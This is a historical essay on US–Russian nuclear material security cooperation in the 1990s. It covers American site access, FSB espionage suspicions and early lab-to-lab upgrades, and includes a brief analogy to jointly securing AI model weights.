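# Espionage suspicions and site access in US–Russian nuclear security cooperation, and what they predict for AI labs

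## Why securing Russian nuclear material required American visits

From 1992 until the mid-2010s, the United States paid for fences, locks, cameras and training at nuclear sites in Russia to keep thieves and terrorists from taking the uranium, plutonium and warheads that Russia had inherited from the Soviet Union. American engineers designed much of this work with Russian colleagues. To do so, they asked to enter buildings that the Soviet state had hidden from them for more than forty years, and the two governments argued over this access for as long as the cooperation lasted.

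### The fear of theft

The Soviet Union produced up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, which is more than a fifth uranium-235, and about 200 tonnes of plutonium. These figures come from *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. Much of the stock lay outside warheads, in containers that one or two people could carry, and it gave off so little radiation that a thief could handle it safely. Such material is called "weapons-usable" because a bomb-maker can use it without enriching it further or separating it from spent fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb, and the US Energy Department thought that less might do.

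The Soviet state had protected this stock mainly by controlling people. According to an analysis from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, it built its weapons plants inside closed cities, which even Soviet citizens needed permission to enter and residents could not freely leave. The KGB screened the workers and kept watching them. Whenever staff handled material, two employees and at least one member of the security services had to be present.

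The bookkeeping was much weaker. Stern (1996), in *U.S. Assistance Programs for Improving MPC&A in the Former Soviet Union* (MPC&A stands for material protection, control and accounting), used interviews with Russian officials to explain why. Plants measured what they produced because they had quotas to meet, and they did not investigate losses within an allowed range. One official compared this to the rule for vodka lorries, whose drivers could arrive a fixed number of bottles short without anybody asking whether those bottles had broken. A worker at Podolsk, near Moscow, exploited this allowance to steal 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. He took it slowly, and no inventory ever showed it missing. Managers also kept surplus off the books to cover bad years. One Russian official estimated that this surplus was perhaps as much as a tenth of production.

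After 1991 the state's control over people weakened, and its accounting for nuclear material did not improve to compensate. Wages arrived months late, and workers in the closed nuclear cities struck repeatedly over back pay in the mid-1990s, according to *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. An official at one large weapons site told GAO that businesspeople and outside workers now came into his city, and that the institutes there knew nothing about their backgrounds. Thieves had already stolen platinum and gold from the site, but no nuclear material.

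Stern lists only a few serious cases. Besides Podolsk, they include nearly two kilograms of enriched uranium stolen from a naval base in 1993 and nearly three kilograms, enriched to 87.7 per cent, that turned up in Prague in December 1994. No case involved enough for a bomb, and American and Russian officials saw little sign of governments or terrorist groups looking for black-market material. But the Podolsk theft had shown that clean records proved very little. In a declassified cable, *Overview of Nuclear Material Protection, Control and Accounting in Russia*, the U.S. Embassy in Moscow reported an American official's judgment that few if any of the systems he had seen would meet US standards, though he found the arrangements at some facilities quite impressive. The case for American help therefore rested on a handful of known thefts and on the fact that nobody, including the Russians,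 knew how many others there might have been.

### The 1991 law and the division of work

The founding law of this cooperation dates from 12 December 1991, two weeks before the Soviet Union formally ended. It is the part of the U.S. Congress' *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* (1991) that deals with Soviet weapons, and is usually called the Nunn-Lugar law after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The dangers Congress listed included the "seizure, theft, sale, or use of nuclear weapons or components". The President could spend up to 400 million dollars on the problem, all from existing Defense Department funds.

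Two provisions of the law are relevant to the later disputes. Congress wanted the programme to use American technology and technicians as far as feasible, so it expected Americans to work on site from the start. It also barred aid unless the President certified, among other things, that the recipient was committed to helping the United States verify the destruction of weapons. Spending began slowly. GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (July 1992) concluded that a lack of money was not the problem, because officials had not yet assigned most of the $400 million to specific projects.

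The Defense Department ran the effort at first. In 1993 it signed agreements with Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan on protecting civilian nuclear material, and specialists from the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, carried them out. In April 1994 the Energy Department opened a second, lab-to-lab track, in which American laboratories worked directly with Russian institutes and plants outside the formal agreements between governments. President Clinton then put the Energy Department in charge of all the work on nuclear material, starting in fiscal year 1996.

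From then on there were two programmes. The Energy Department ran Material Protection, Control and Accounting (the materials protection programme). The Defense Department ran Cooperative Threat Reduction, the Nunn-Lugar programme in the strict sense, and remained responsible for the security of warheads in storage and in transit. Their responsibilities overlapped somewhat, because the Energy Department also began to secure some naval warheads after the Russian Navy asked it to in 1998. By the time of GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), the two departments had committed 1.8 billion dollars to guarding Russian weapons and materials against theft, and about 98 per cent of it had gone to nuclear sites.

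### What an upgrade consists of

A system for guarding nuclear material uses fences, guards and vault doors to keep people out, seals, badges and cameras to monitor the material, and inventories and measurements to show whether any is missing. The Energy Department installed these systems in two stages, which GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) describes.

Rapid upgrades came first. Workers bricked up the windows of storage buildings, installed stronger doors with better locks, sealed containers, and marked off areas that only authorised staff could enter. Sites also began requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled material. These cheap measures gave a site basic control while the slower work went on. Comprehensive upgrades added electronic sensors and motion detectors, closed-circuit television, a central alarm station where guards could monitor the cameras and alarms,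 and computerised accounting in place of paper ledgers. At Mayak, a major plutonium producer in the Urals, the Americans paid for interlocking one-tonne concrete blocks to cover trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. Each container got a bar code and a seal that shows tampering, and the site added sensors and cameras around them.

The Energy Department issued rules for these designs in 1998. Teams were to put several kinds of barriers close to the material, since a thief may find a way around anything at the outer fence. Material most readily usable in a bomb got the most protection. To spread the budget over as much material as possible, the department planned first against a single employee or a small group of criminals, and left attacks by terrorists with explosives for later.

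Stern quotes an official of Minatom, the Russian Ministry of Atomic Energy, who recalled that in Soviet times "nobody even considered the possibility of workers stealing nuclear materials". The Soviet security system was designed to keep out terrorists and American spies. Americans could have strengthened a site's perimeter without seeing much behind it. But a worker who steals is already inside, so Americans helping to prevent theft would need to see the vault, the workroom and the exit to plan security for them.

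### The Energy Department's reasons for going inside

Physical access means permission for American staff to enter the building they are helping to secure. Energy Department officials told GAO they wanted access to confirm what material a building held, design a suitable system, check that workers had installed the equipment properly, and check that the site was using it as intended.

Mistakes at sites in Russia give some support to each of these reasons. At Tomsk-7, a closed city in Siberia, the American team did not verify the type of material and put security systems around material that posed little risk of proliferation. To design a system, teams needed to know what a building held and how easily somebody could turn it into a weapon, because the choice of equipment depends on both. Some sites let them see only the outer perimeter, from which they could tell neither. At a research institute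 in Lytkarino, the strengthened doors did not work as barriers and needed replacing.

The evidence for the fourth reason is the most direct, because GAO's auditors toured nine sites and saw problems that a list of delivered equipment would not have shown. Staff at one site had left the gate of the central storage building open and unguarded during the day so employees would not have to use the combination locks. At another, the guards did not react when the visitors set off the metal detectors, and the monitors meant to detect nuclear material leaving the site were not working. A third had received heavy containers that bolt to the floor, but some were empty while material remained in the old ones.

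These four reasons did not make every visit indispensable. In January 2000 the Energy Department agreed to consider photographs, videotape and written certificates where Russia refused entry, though it still preferred access. Photographs can show that a door hangs properly, but they are a poor guide to what a sealed can contains or which route an employee would choose for carrying it out. The substitutes therefore suited later checks better than the work that had to come first, which was confirming what material was present and designing its protection. Even a visit had limits, since auditors who found a gate shut one day could not tell whether it would be shut the next.

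### Where the material was, and who could enter

Russia kept weapons-usable material at three kinds of site. Civilian sites made reactor fuel or did research. Naval fuel sites stored highly enriched uranium for submarine and icebreaker reactors. The weapons complex was ten closed cities where Minatom designed, built and dismantled warheads and their components. Early in 2001 the Energy Department counted 252 buildings that needed better security: 89 civilian, 36 naval and 127 in the weapons complex. It estimated that they held 603 tonnes of material, enough for almost 40,000 bombs, with most of it in the weapons complex.

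Stern points out that Soviet planners did not consider civilian institutes likely targets for foreign spies, so those institutes had only minimal protection. Russia could open them to Americans without revealing many secrets. The weapons complex held far more nuclear material, but also far more that Russia wished to hide. By 2003, Americans had almost finished work at the civilian and naval fuel sites but still could not enter nearly three quarters of the buildings in the weapons complex.

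The first obstacle was geographic, because Russia's closed cities outlived the Soviet Union. Aftergood (2011), in *Russia's Closed Cities as Tourist Destinations*, cited the Russian edition of *Forbes*, which counted 42 closed territories, including those of the Defence Ministry and the space agency, behind barbed wire and armed patrols. Visitors needed a special pass, which was easiest to get for people with close relatives inside.

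The second obstacle was legal. Russia adopted a law on state secrets in July 1993, while the two governments were negotiating their first agreement on nuclear material. *On State Secrets* (1993) governs how the state classifies and protects information, and it binds legislative, executive and judicial bodies. On 30 November 1995, President Yeltsin approved the list of what counted as secret in a decree that the Federation of American Scientists published in English as *Russian Presidential Edict No. 1203* (1995). The American documentary programme Frontline said in *Boris Yeltsin's new secrecy measures on nuclear material issues* that the decree extended secrecy and in effect banned discussion of nuclear theft. Two months before the decree, Clinton had ordered American agencies to speed up joint work on that subject. National security and the secrecy law were both reasons for Minatom's later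 refusal to allow entry.

### What a visitor learns on the way

Before installing anything, American and Russian staff carried out a vulnerability assessment, an estimate of how likely the existing defences were to stop a theft. Anyone who takes part in one comes away with four kinds of knowledge:

- the type and amount of material in the building, and the form it takes;
- the layout, meaning which rooms hold the material and which doors and corridors lead to them;
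- the weak points, such as a broken fence or an alarm cable that an intruder could cut;
- the guards' response: how many come, how they communicate, what they carry and whether they react at all.

An engineer needs most of this information to place sensors well. A thief would want it too, and so would a foreign intelligence service, though the service might care less about the doors than about how much plutonium Russia kept and where. The United States also treated some of the information as sensitive. The amount of material it had helped protect in Russia's weapons complex was classified, and GAO left it out of its public report.

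Stern found the Russians' reluctance to show their sites understandable, since many had broken fences and inadequate controls. She also noted that the main purpose of the Soviet system had been to keep American spies out, and that many of the people who had run it were still in their jobs when Americans arrived to help. A US official told her that persuading Minatom of the visitors' good faith had taken "a prolonged period of socialization". Persuading the FSB, the domestic security service that succeeded the KGB, was even harder.

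American visitors found it hard to demonstrate good faith because an honest helper and a spy would behave the same way during a visit. Both would ask how much plutonium the vault held, where the cameras did not reach and how soon the guards would arrive, and both would write down the answers. The difference lay in how they used their notes at home, where their Russian hosts could not watch.

Proposals for joint hardening, in which rival states would help each other protect their AI laboratories from theft by third parties, or agree to protect them, run into the same problem. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A foreign expert who tests how well a laboratory guards its weights also learns where they are and how a thief might reach them.

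## Why the Russian security service suspected American visitors

The Federal Security Service (FSB) could bar American engineers from closed nuclear cities. Its main tasks at nuclear sites were to catch foreign spies, protect state secrets and prevent terrorism. It refused Americans more often from the late 1990s. Its officers seldom explained their reasons in public, but one did in 2001, in the closed city of Sarov.

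### The Sarov officer's account

Sarov, formerly Arzamas-16, had two nuclear weapons sites. The Institute of Experimental Physics designed warheads, and the Avangard plant assembled and dismantled them. On 20 December 2001 a local newspaper, *Gorodskoy Kuryer*, printed remarks by Nikolay Zelenkin, deputy head of the city's FSB office. *The FSB and the U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Partnership* (Bukharin, 2003) quotes his remarks at length in English.

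Zelenkin said that foreign intelligence services had considerably increased their efforts against Sarov. Over the previous three or four years, the US Energy Department and its main laboratories had hired many people who called themselves retired military officers and who worked in security, administration or management. "Obviously, this is a cover," he said. He said their main task was to collect any information they could about Sarov's facilities, and that foreign services were interested even in the city's economic and social conditions. After each foreign delegation left, the FSB reviewed what the visitors had asked the staff, what they had discussed and what had interested them. He believed that foreign services were trying to dismantle Russia's nuclear complex. In 2001 the FSB's Moscow headquarters and its Sarov office refused entry to about ten delegations, mainly from American laboratories.

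Zelenkin's figure of ten refused delegations is probably sound, because his own office had helped to refuse them. But the claim that the retired officers' jobs were a cover was his own conclusion, and in the passage Bukharin quotes he named no officer, no recruited Russian and no lost document. The date may also matter. *Striking a Balance*, Talmadge's 2005 history of the cooperation, cites an article in the same day's newspaper about the security officers' professional holiday, when a deputy head would have wanted to show that his office had been busy.

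### How the service looked for spies

Bukharin, a researcher at Princeton University, warns that the FSB is secretive and that any account from open sources is somewhat speculative. For its methods he relied on a Russian book of 2001, Iosif Legan's *KGB-FSB: Looking from the Inside*. As he reconstructs them, the work has four stages:

1. **Prediction.** Analysts build up a picture of a foreign intelligence service, identify its officers and agents, and forecast what it will try to learn.
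2. **Study of visitors.** Officers examine the biographies and itineraries of suspects and analyse foreign visits to sensitive sites.
3. **Surveillance.** Officers follow suspects secretly to confirm which service they work for, find their personal weaknesses, learn their plans and notice any approach to a Russian citizen. They then investigate that citizen thoroughly.
4. **Disruption.** Officers steer the foreign service towards targets of little value, feed it false information, try to recruit its agents and expose those who are too active. In a closed city they can also simply refuse entry.

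The service also judges its results against the forecast. If analysts have predicted a campaign against Sarov and the local office finds no spies, its superiors may conclude that the office failed rather than that the forecast was wrong.

In the 1990s, many FSB officers believed that the end of the Soviet Union had made Russia easier to spy on. Foreign services could now work from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet republics, and their agents could pose as businesspeople or charity workers. Officers also worried that Russians would approach foreign services and offer to sell secret documents. Unpaid wages added to this worry, as they did to American fears of uranium theft. The officers had a precedent for seeing laboratories as targets, since Soviet spies in the United States and Britain had helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb.

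The FSB did not decide what counted as a nuclear secret. Bukharin gives the example of the isotopic composition of Russian weapons plutonium (the proportions of its different forms), which only Minatom could declassify, in consultation with the Defence Ministry. So even if American officials persuaded Minatom that a fact was harmless, the FSB could still refuse them entry.

### The Pope case

In 2000, Russian authorities in Moscow arrested Edmond Pope, an American businessman who had once worked in US naval intelligence and was in Russia representing a small company. They accused him of trying to buy reports containing classified information on the Squall, a very fast torpedo. A court sentenced him to 20 years, and President Putin then pardoned him and sent him home. The case was unrelated to the nuclear programmes, but it is the best public example of how the FSB reasoned about a visitor.

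The FSB had already concluded that Western services wanted the Squall torpedo, and the Russian government had stopped Canada from buying several from Kyrgyzstan. When officers learned of Pope's career and looked at which institutes he visited, they put him under almost continuous surveillance. They saw him step into a metro carriage and straight out again on his way to meetings, and they thought he chose meeting places that were hard to watch. He bought the most controversial report informally and paid cash. The FSB decided that Daniel Kiely, the technical expert he had brought with him, was there to judge the information and direct its collection. Reports that US naval intelligence allowed its people to pose as businessmen added to the suspicion.

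Each of these facts has a possible innocent explanation. A man who has left naval intelligence may well go into business in the field he knows. A foreigner may board the wrong train, or may correctly suspect that somebody is following him. Anyone who buys technical reports without being able to judge them needs an expert. Together, the facts gave the FSB good reason to watch Pope but did not prove that he was working for a government. Bukharin's sources for the case include the FSB's film and press statement, so his account is a better guide to how the investigators thought than to what Pope was doing.

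### Why the method finds too many spies

Bukharin argues that forecasts based on the worst case and on suspicious readings of ambiguous signs push officers to find spies even where there are none. In his examples, a man who often checks his inside pocket may seem to be operating a hidden device, and one who often looks behind him may seem to be checking for surveillance.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose 500 foreigners visit a site, five of them are intelligence officers, and all five look over their shoulders in the street. If one in ten of the other 495 does the same, about 50 honest visitors will also attract attention, and only about one in eleven of the people who attract attention will be a spy. An officer who assumes the worst will write reports on all 55, and the next forecast will draw on those reports.

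The service also had its own reasons to want spy cases. Between 1991 and 1999 it had eight directors and was repeatedly reorganised. It lost many of its best officers to retirement or private business, and it had less money and fewer informants. Bukharin cites some Russian observers who thought the FSB gained politically by pursuing real and imaginary spies, including scientists, journalists and environmentalists. Individual officers could gain too. Nikolai Patrushev, who then headed the FSB, recalled that teachers at the KGB academy told students to "consider yourself lucky" if they ever took part in an espionage case.

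The case of Igor Sutyagin, a defence analyst at the USA and Canada Institute in Moscow, suggests how hard it was for a suspect to clear himself. The FSB arrested him in October 1999, according to Time. Early reports suggested that prosecutors would charge him with passing state secrets to representatives of the American or British government. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reported that by early 2001 investigators had apparently concluded that he had no access to state secrets, as he had always claimed. His trial was still due to resume, reportedly on a different accusation. The foundation saw the case as part of an FSB campaign to frighten Russian defence specialists away from Western colleagues.

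### Why policy hardened from 1998

Officers with this training served throughout the early 1990s, when Americans entered some of Russia's most secret institutes, so habitual suspicion alone cannot explain why the FSB became stricter at the end of the decade. The change was also gradual. Drawing on Bukharin, Bunn and Luongo's *Renewing the Partnership* (2000), Talmadge dates the first formal controls on what nuclear sites could negotiate for themselves to late 1995 and 1996.

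In Talmadge's account, two changes of personnel in 1998 made the controls much tighter. Viktor Mikhailov, a known hawk who had often persuaded the security services that the cooperation served Russia, resigned as head of Minatom amid accusations of corruption. In the same year Vladimir Putin took over the FSB, which gained influence as he became prime minister in 1999 and president in 2000. Former FSB officials moved into senior posts at Minatom, including offices that oversaw the work with Americans. The FSB also continued to place its people in nuclear institutes as "deputy directors for security". A Russian participant told Talmadge that these deputies were highly sceptical of the cooperation and determined to enforce the secrecy law. The new officials tended to deny that Russian sites had a security problem.

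Relations between the two countries were also getting worse. NATO was taking in former Soviet allies, and in 1999 it bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo. The Los Angeles Times article *East-West Mistrust Hasn't Crumbled, as Arrest Shows* quotes Michael McFaul, an American specialist on Russia, as saying that the new suspicion began with NATO's expansion but that "the seminal event was Kosovo". Before the bombing, he said, a minority of liberals in Russia could still argue that expansion did no harm.

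American decisions made the suspicion worse. In 1997 the Energy Department merged the lab-to-lab work into its government programme, and officials took over negotiations that scientists had led. Talmadge reports that the FSB trusted American officials even less than American scientists. Under the new arrangement, FSB officers also had no part in early project planning. In 1999 the department refused to sign new contracts at the most sensitive weapons sites unless Russia gave Americans more access. Some in the Russian services took this as confirmation that the scientific cooperation had been a pretext for spying. Meanwhile, Russian media reported alleged American espionage at the sites, and even frequent American visitors now waited six weeks for a visa.

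Kosovo and NATO were probably not the decisive cause, since they should have harmed every part of the nuclear work, and Talmadge points out that the Russian Navy's cooperation with the same American department went on well through those years. The bad relations probably made it easier for officials to refuse, but where they refused depended on the new people at Minatom and in the institutes, and on the FSB's exclusion from planning.

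### One service, two jobs

The FSB was also responsible for preventing terrorism at nuclear sites, which gave it reasons to want what the Americans were offering. Its officers inspected storage buildings and checked that alarms were on and guards walked their patrols. If terrorists attacked a nuclear site, the head of the local FSB office automatically took command. In 1998 the FSB's Chelyabinsk directorate reported that it had prevented the theft of 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

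Bukharin retells a journalist's 2001 account of an exercise in which Vympel, the FSB unit that responds to terrorism at nuclear facilities, practised breaking into Sarov. Its men first set up a small business offering children tours of religious sites, and worked from a nearby women's monastery. While exploring under this cover, they found that divers could enter the city along the river Satis. Another group started about 30 kilometres away, got past the patrols and perimeter alarms, and secretly entered the protected area of the Avangard plant.

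The exercise gave the FSB reasons both to welcome foreign help and to refuse it. It showed that determined intruders could reach a warhead plant, the kind of weakness that American sensors and alarms could help correct. It also showed how much a group could learn about Sarov by posing as a harmless business, which Zelenkin accused the Americans of doing.

The two duties carried different risks for FSB officers. An officer who admitted a delegation was responsible for whatever its members learned, while one who refused might leave a building with poor alarms, but nobody would blame him unless a thief came. Bukharin thought the hostage crisis at a Moscow theatre in October 2002 had probably made terrorism the FSB's top concern, but he still saw an inevitable tension between working with the West and a counterintelligence mission that treated the West as an adversary.

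The FSB cooperated with Americans on other subjects. It had a direct line to the CIA and FBI offices in Moscow, signed an agreement with the US Drug Enforcement Administration in 1999 and shared intelligence for the war in Afghanistan. It had also wanted a general cooperation agreement with the United States, which Washington declined to sign. In these exchanges each side chose what to hand over. A visit to a nuclear site gave the FSB less control, because it could not be sure what the visitors would notice.

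### What the United States learned

There is good evidence that American visitors learned things of value to an intelligence service. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, led the American side of the early exchanges. In *Doomed to Cooperate* (Phippen 2020), an interview for the laboratory's magazine, he said he was best able to judge the Russians' skill in 1992, when Americans visited the Russian weapons laboratories. The Americans had expected a clear lead in computer modelling, but their hosts showed them three-dimensional calculations of implosions, the inward explosions that set off a nuclear bomb. Hecker called the work "exquisite". When he asked how they had managed on computers a thousand times worse than his, they told him that powerful machines had made the Americans lazy.

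The director of an American weapons laboratory came home with a better estimate of his rivals. The Russians had chosen to show their work and were evidently proud of it, but their government feared giving away this kind of knowledge. Hecker recalled that Moscow had been very worried that Americans would learn too much, and he accepted that the exchanges carried that risk.

The security work gave the Americans more practical knowledge. The Energy Department needed a count of buildings and tonnes of nuclear material to plan its spending, but a Russian counterintelligence officer could fairly have called that count an American inventory of his country's nuclear stocks.

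It is less clear what became of the observations that individual travellers brought home. GAO (2000) examined the controls on foreign travel by Energy Department contractors at Los Alamos and three other laboratories. A press account of the audit, Route Fifty's *GAO* (2000), reports 75 documented espionage attempts since 1995, during 1,500 trips to 25 countries that the department considered sensitive, including Russia. That is one attempt for every twenty trips, though the laboratories counted in different ways, and the government classified the names of the countries involved. The auditors wanted the department to brief travellers better before they left and debrief them on their return, so that it could see how often foreign services approached them.

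The stated purpose of the debriefing was to protect American secrets, but an official asking a scientist about approaches made to her in Sarov could as easily ask what she saw there. The audit is therefore evidence that scientists' observations could reach the US government through the debriefing, but not that intelligence officers used it to study Russian plants.

Zelenkin's claim about retired officers may have been partly right. Los Alamos National Laboratory now says that most of its counterintelligence officers and analysts come from the FBI, the CIA or other intelligence agencies, and that the office handles visits by foreign scientists. That statement is recent, but events at the time offer a plausible explanation for the hiring he described. In 1999 a congressional committee reported on Chinese nuclear espionage, and a presidential board criticised security lapses at the weapons laboratories.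 The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Redmond Panel* (2000) then proposed ways to improve counterintelligence there. Laboratories under such pressure would hire people with intelligence careers for security jobs. An FSB officer who studied their biographies would have found former intelligence officers, although their job was to stop spies at home.

American intelligence used science as a cover elsewhere. The CIA secretly spent millions of dollars on scientific conferences so that its officers could approach Iranian nuclear scientists and press them to defect, according to ProPublica's *How the CIA Staged Sham Academic Conferences to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program*. The academics who attended and spoke did not know the CIA was behind the events. The operation shows that the FSB's general fear was reasonable, though it proves nothing about Russia.

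Published memoirs cannot settle whether any American visitors were spying. Hecker's two-volume history of the cooperation, also called *Doomed to Cooperate*, began as a joint project with Russian laboratory directors. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, they planned to collect accounts from scientists at both countries' weapons laboratories. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the Russians withdrew as editors but told Hecker to use their articles, which classification reviewers had already cleared. A reviewer would have removed any account of a real intelligence operation, so the absence of one from the book is weak evidence that none took place.

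It is therefore well documented that Americans learned useful things in Russia, but the claim that intelligence officers came to Sarov in disguise rests on Zelenkin's word. The lack of public evidence counts only a little against the claim, since a successful operation would have stayed secret.

### Why good conduct was not enough

In 1994, when the materials protection programme was starting, US Energy Department officials went to the Moscow headquarters of the FSB's immediate predecessor to explain the programme's aims and give assurances that it was not another American espionage operation. Two years later, Stern found that Russian suspicion persisted. Dishonest officials would have given the same assurances, so the visit could not prove that the programme was not a cover for spying.

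Years of correct behaviour could not prove that a visitor was not a spy, since a well-trained spy would behave correctly too. Even if the security service had been certain that an engineer wanted only to stop thieves, she would still have gone home knowing the layout of a vault, and her government could have asked her about it.

The FSB could be just as hard on Russians it had supervised itself. In 2022 Russian authorities arrested the physicist Dmitry Kolker for allegedly passing state secrets to China, and he died in detention three days later. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that an FSB employee had gone with him to China and forbidden him to lecture in English. The case comes from a harsher period, but it suggests that an FSB escort did not protect a scientist from later accusations.

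The FSB's suspicion did not always lead to a refusal. In the mid-1990s Russian scientists brought its officers into the first informal talks about how to secure a building, and Talmadge reports that this made the service much less likely to block the work later. Officers who help plan a visit know beforehand which rooms the guests will see, and can decide whether to accept that without having to judge the guests' motives.

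## Arzamas-16 and the Kurchatov Institute, 1992–1996: access arranged by scientists

The scientists who brought Russian security officers into their planning also gained access to Russia's secret nuclear sites before the diplomats did. In March 1994, Minatom, Russia's atomic energy ministry, turned down a US government proposal to help protect nuclear material at two factories that made reactor fuel. Three months later, the director of Los Alamos signed contracts for similar work at Arzamas-16, where Soviet physicists had built their first atomic bomb.

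### One upgrade from two years of talks

The Defense Department opened talks with Minatom early in 1992, with about $10 million to spend on nuclear material. According to a senior US official quoted by Talmadge, interagency committees wrote talking points, a few diplomats delivered them, and each bureaucracy then considered the other's answer, so the two governments had one real exchange every few months. The Defense, Energy and State Departments had to agree among themselves before each round, and afterwards they counted any change in their position as a concession to the Russians.

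Minatom at first wanted Americans only at civilian sites, and only where there was no weapons-usable material. Stern reports that the ministry suggested two production lines for low-enriched uranium, at Elektrostal near Moscow and at Novosibirsk. Low-enriched uranium can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, so a thief had little reason to want it. In September 1993 the two governments agreed on a single model upgrade, on the Elektrostal line. The agreement did not cover the thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the same plant.

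American negotiators hoped to move on to highly enriched uranium once the first project had gone well, and in March 1994 they proposed demonstrations at two factories that made fuel from it. According to GAO, Minatom replied that the matter was sensitive and that the two sides needed experience with low-enriched uranium first. That summer the Americans offered quick repairs at key sites, and the Russians again objected to letting them in. Minatom finally promised access to five sites in January 1995, but it kept the survey teams out until June, partly because its officials were fighting over who was in charge. By then the United States had spent about $1.5 million of the $30 million it had allocated.

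The Elektrostal project was slightly better than its plans suggested, because the building with the low-enriched uranium line also had a line for highly enriched uranium. The equipment that workers installed there in 1995 would help to protect both.

### Physicists who already knew each other

Some weapons scientists had followed each other's work since the 1960s. Max Fowler of Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii of Arzamas-16 both used explosives to compress magnetic fields to very high strengths. In Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table of American participants, Fowler recalled first hearing of Pavlovskii in 1965, when the Soviet authorities let him submit papers to a conference but not attend it. The two met in 1982 and became friends.

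Fowler said that each man was also trying to learn what the other knew, and that this may have been part of the pleasure of their talks. The US Air Force was so impressed by one of Pavlovskii's generators that it asked Los Alamos to copy it. Pavlovskii happened to attend a 1983 conference talk about the copy, and his questions became so awkward that Fowler interrupted the speaker and admitted the copying. Years later Pavlovskii asked the Americans why they had not simply ordered one from him. In 1989 he wrote to Fowler proposing a joint research programme, but Fowler had no way to reply.

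The FSB could have opened a file on either man. Neither seems to have believed the other was uninterested in his secrets, and their friendship survived an open admission of copying. They trusted each other to be frank. American officials asked for more trust than that when they assured the security service that they were not spying.

A second group of scientists met through arms control. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it, and each accused the other of cheating. In 1988 they tried out ways of checking compliance by letting each other measure the yield of a nuclear explosion at their test sites. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. That January, 20 Americans flew to the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the first Americans to visit one. At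 dinner they met Viktor Mikhailov, then the director of a research institute, who was running Minatom four years later.

### From physics to fences

In December 1991 Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, proposed joint research to Energy Secretary James Watkins. He argued that Russian weapons scientists with peaceful work to do would be less likely to sell their skills abroad. In February 1992 he and the director of the Livermore laboratory flew to Arzamas-16, and the heads of the Russian institutes came to the United States.

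Watkins approved only pure science, because he considered security a matter for the government talks. His department gave permission and helped with travel but paid nothing, so the laboratories used their directors' discretionary funds. The first contract, in October 1992, joined Los Alamos and the Institute of Experimental Physics at Arzamas-16 in work on strong magnetic fields, Fowler and Pavlovskii's subject. The experiments took place in 1993.

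Hecker wrote to the next energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, early in 1993 about the need for better control of nuclear material in Russia. A year later he still had no answer. In January 1994 he signed an umbrella contract with Arzamas-16, which set general terms so that the scientists would not have to renegotiate them for every project. At the same meeting they drew up a plan for securing nuclear material, although they had no permission to carry it out.

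Charles Curtis, the new under secretary of energy, gave that permission when he first met Hecker in April 1994. Curtis had seen the government talks fail and told Hecker to go ahead while he found the money. Russian approval took one weekend of telephone calls between Arzamas-16 and Mikhailov's office in Moscow. Within six weeks Hecker was in Arzamas-16 signing six contracts. He signed others with Chelyabinsk-70, the second Russian weapons design institute, and with the Kurchatov Institute, a civilian research centre in Moscow.

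Steve Younger of Los Alamos watched Vladimir Belugin, the director of the institute at Arzamas-16, pause with a pen in his hand. Younger guessed that Belugin was thinking about the risk he was taking and hoping the Americans had told him the truth. If one of the visitors had turned out to be a spy, Russian investigators would probably have started with Belugin.

### Building 116

Building 116 at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow housed a reactor in which physicists tested a model of a power source for spacecraft. Its fuel was highly enriched uranium, about 80 kilograms according to GAO and 70 according to Stern, enough for about three bombs. The reactor ran at almost no power, so the fuel was not very radioactive and a thief could have handled it. For several years after the Cold War, only a dilapidated chain-link fence and an unarmed night watchman protected this uranium. The building had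 no equipment to stop an employee from stealing fuel.

Two months after the joint work began, the teams had put up a new fence with sensors, cameras and better lighting. People leaving the building passed a metal detector and a monitor that detected nuclear material. The storage areas had alarms and controlled entry, and a computer kept the records of nuclear material. Much of the equipment was Russian. According to Talmadge, the scientists' first months of security work at the Kurchatov Institute and Arzamas-16 cost less than two million dollars in total.

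The Kurchatov Institute was an easy place to start because it did not belong to Minatom and its reactors revealed little about bombs. The upgrade also covered only a small part of the several tonnes of material the institute held. In March 1995, GAO auditors visited another site at the institute. It held several hundred kilograms of weapons-usable material and had one unarmed guard and no fence of its own. The auditors walked in without showing identification, although their escort had cleared the visit beforehand. The National Academies' *Findings and Recommendations* reported that later inventories in several Kurchatov buildings had turned up numerous errors in the records.

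Arzamas-16 was the harder test, and the first project there was a demonstration. In March 1995 the Institute of Experimental Physics showed a model system with computerised accounts, a device for measuring material inside closed containers, and a store with cameras, seals and motion detectors. The demonstration had no direct effect on the protection of weapons-usable material, GAO noted, but it persuaded Mikhailov. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials*, he had the whole system moved to Minatom's headquarters in Moscow that May and showed it to officials, plant managers and journalists. Rose Gottemoeller, then on the US National Security Council staff, told Talmadge that the Americans had given up knocking on Minatom's door, and "then suddenly Minatom was knocking on our door".

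By the end of 1996 the laboratories had started work at nine sites. Besides the first three, these were two institutes in Moscow and Obninsk, the plutonium sites at Tomsk-7 and Krasnoyarsk-26, and two uranium enrichment plants. Five of the nine held more than a tonne of highly enriched uranium and more than a tonne of plutonium. The government track had improved after the Energy Department brought laboratory experts into its headquarters, and by then it had reached 17 sites. Only one of these, Mayak, held that much of both materials. The Russians refused entry to any part of Mayak whose equivalent at Hanford, an American plutonium site, was closed to Russians.

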